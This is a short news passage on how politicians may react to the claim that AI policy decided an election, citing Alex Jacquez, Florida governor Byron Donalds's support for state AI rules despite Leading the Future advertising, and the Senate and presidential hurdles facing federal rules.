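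Politicians may act on the claim that AI decided the election even if the claim is wrong. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser now at a progressive advocacy group, told reporters that members of Congress would now fear voters more than the AI industry's money. Byron Donalds, the Republican elected governor of Florida, had already supported state AI rules despite more than $2 million of advertising from Leading the Future. New federal rules would still need Republican votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.
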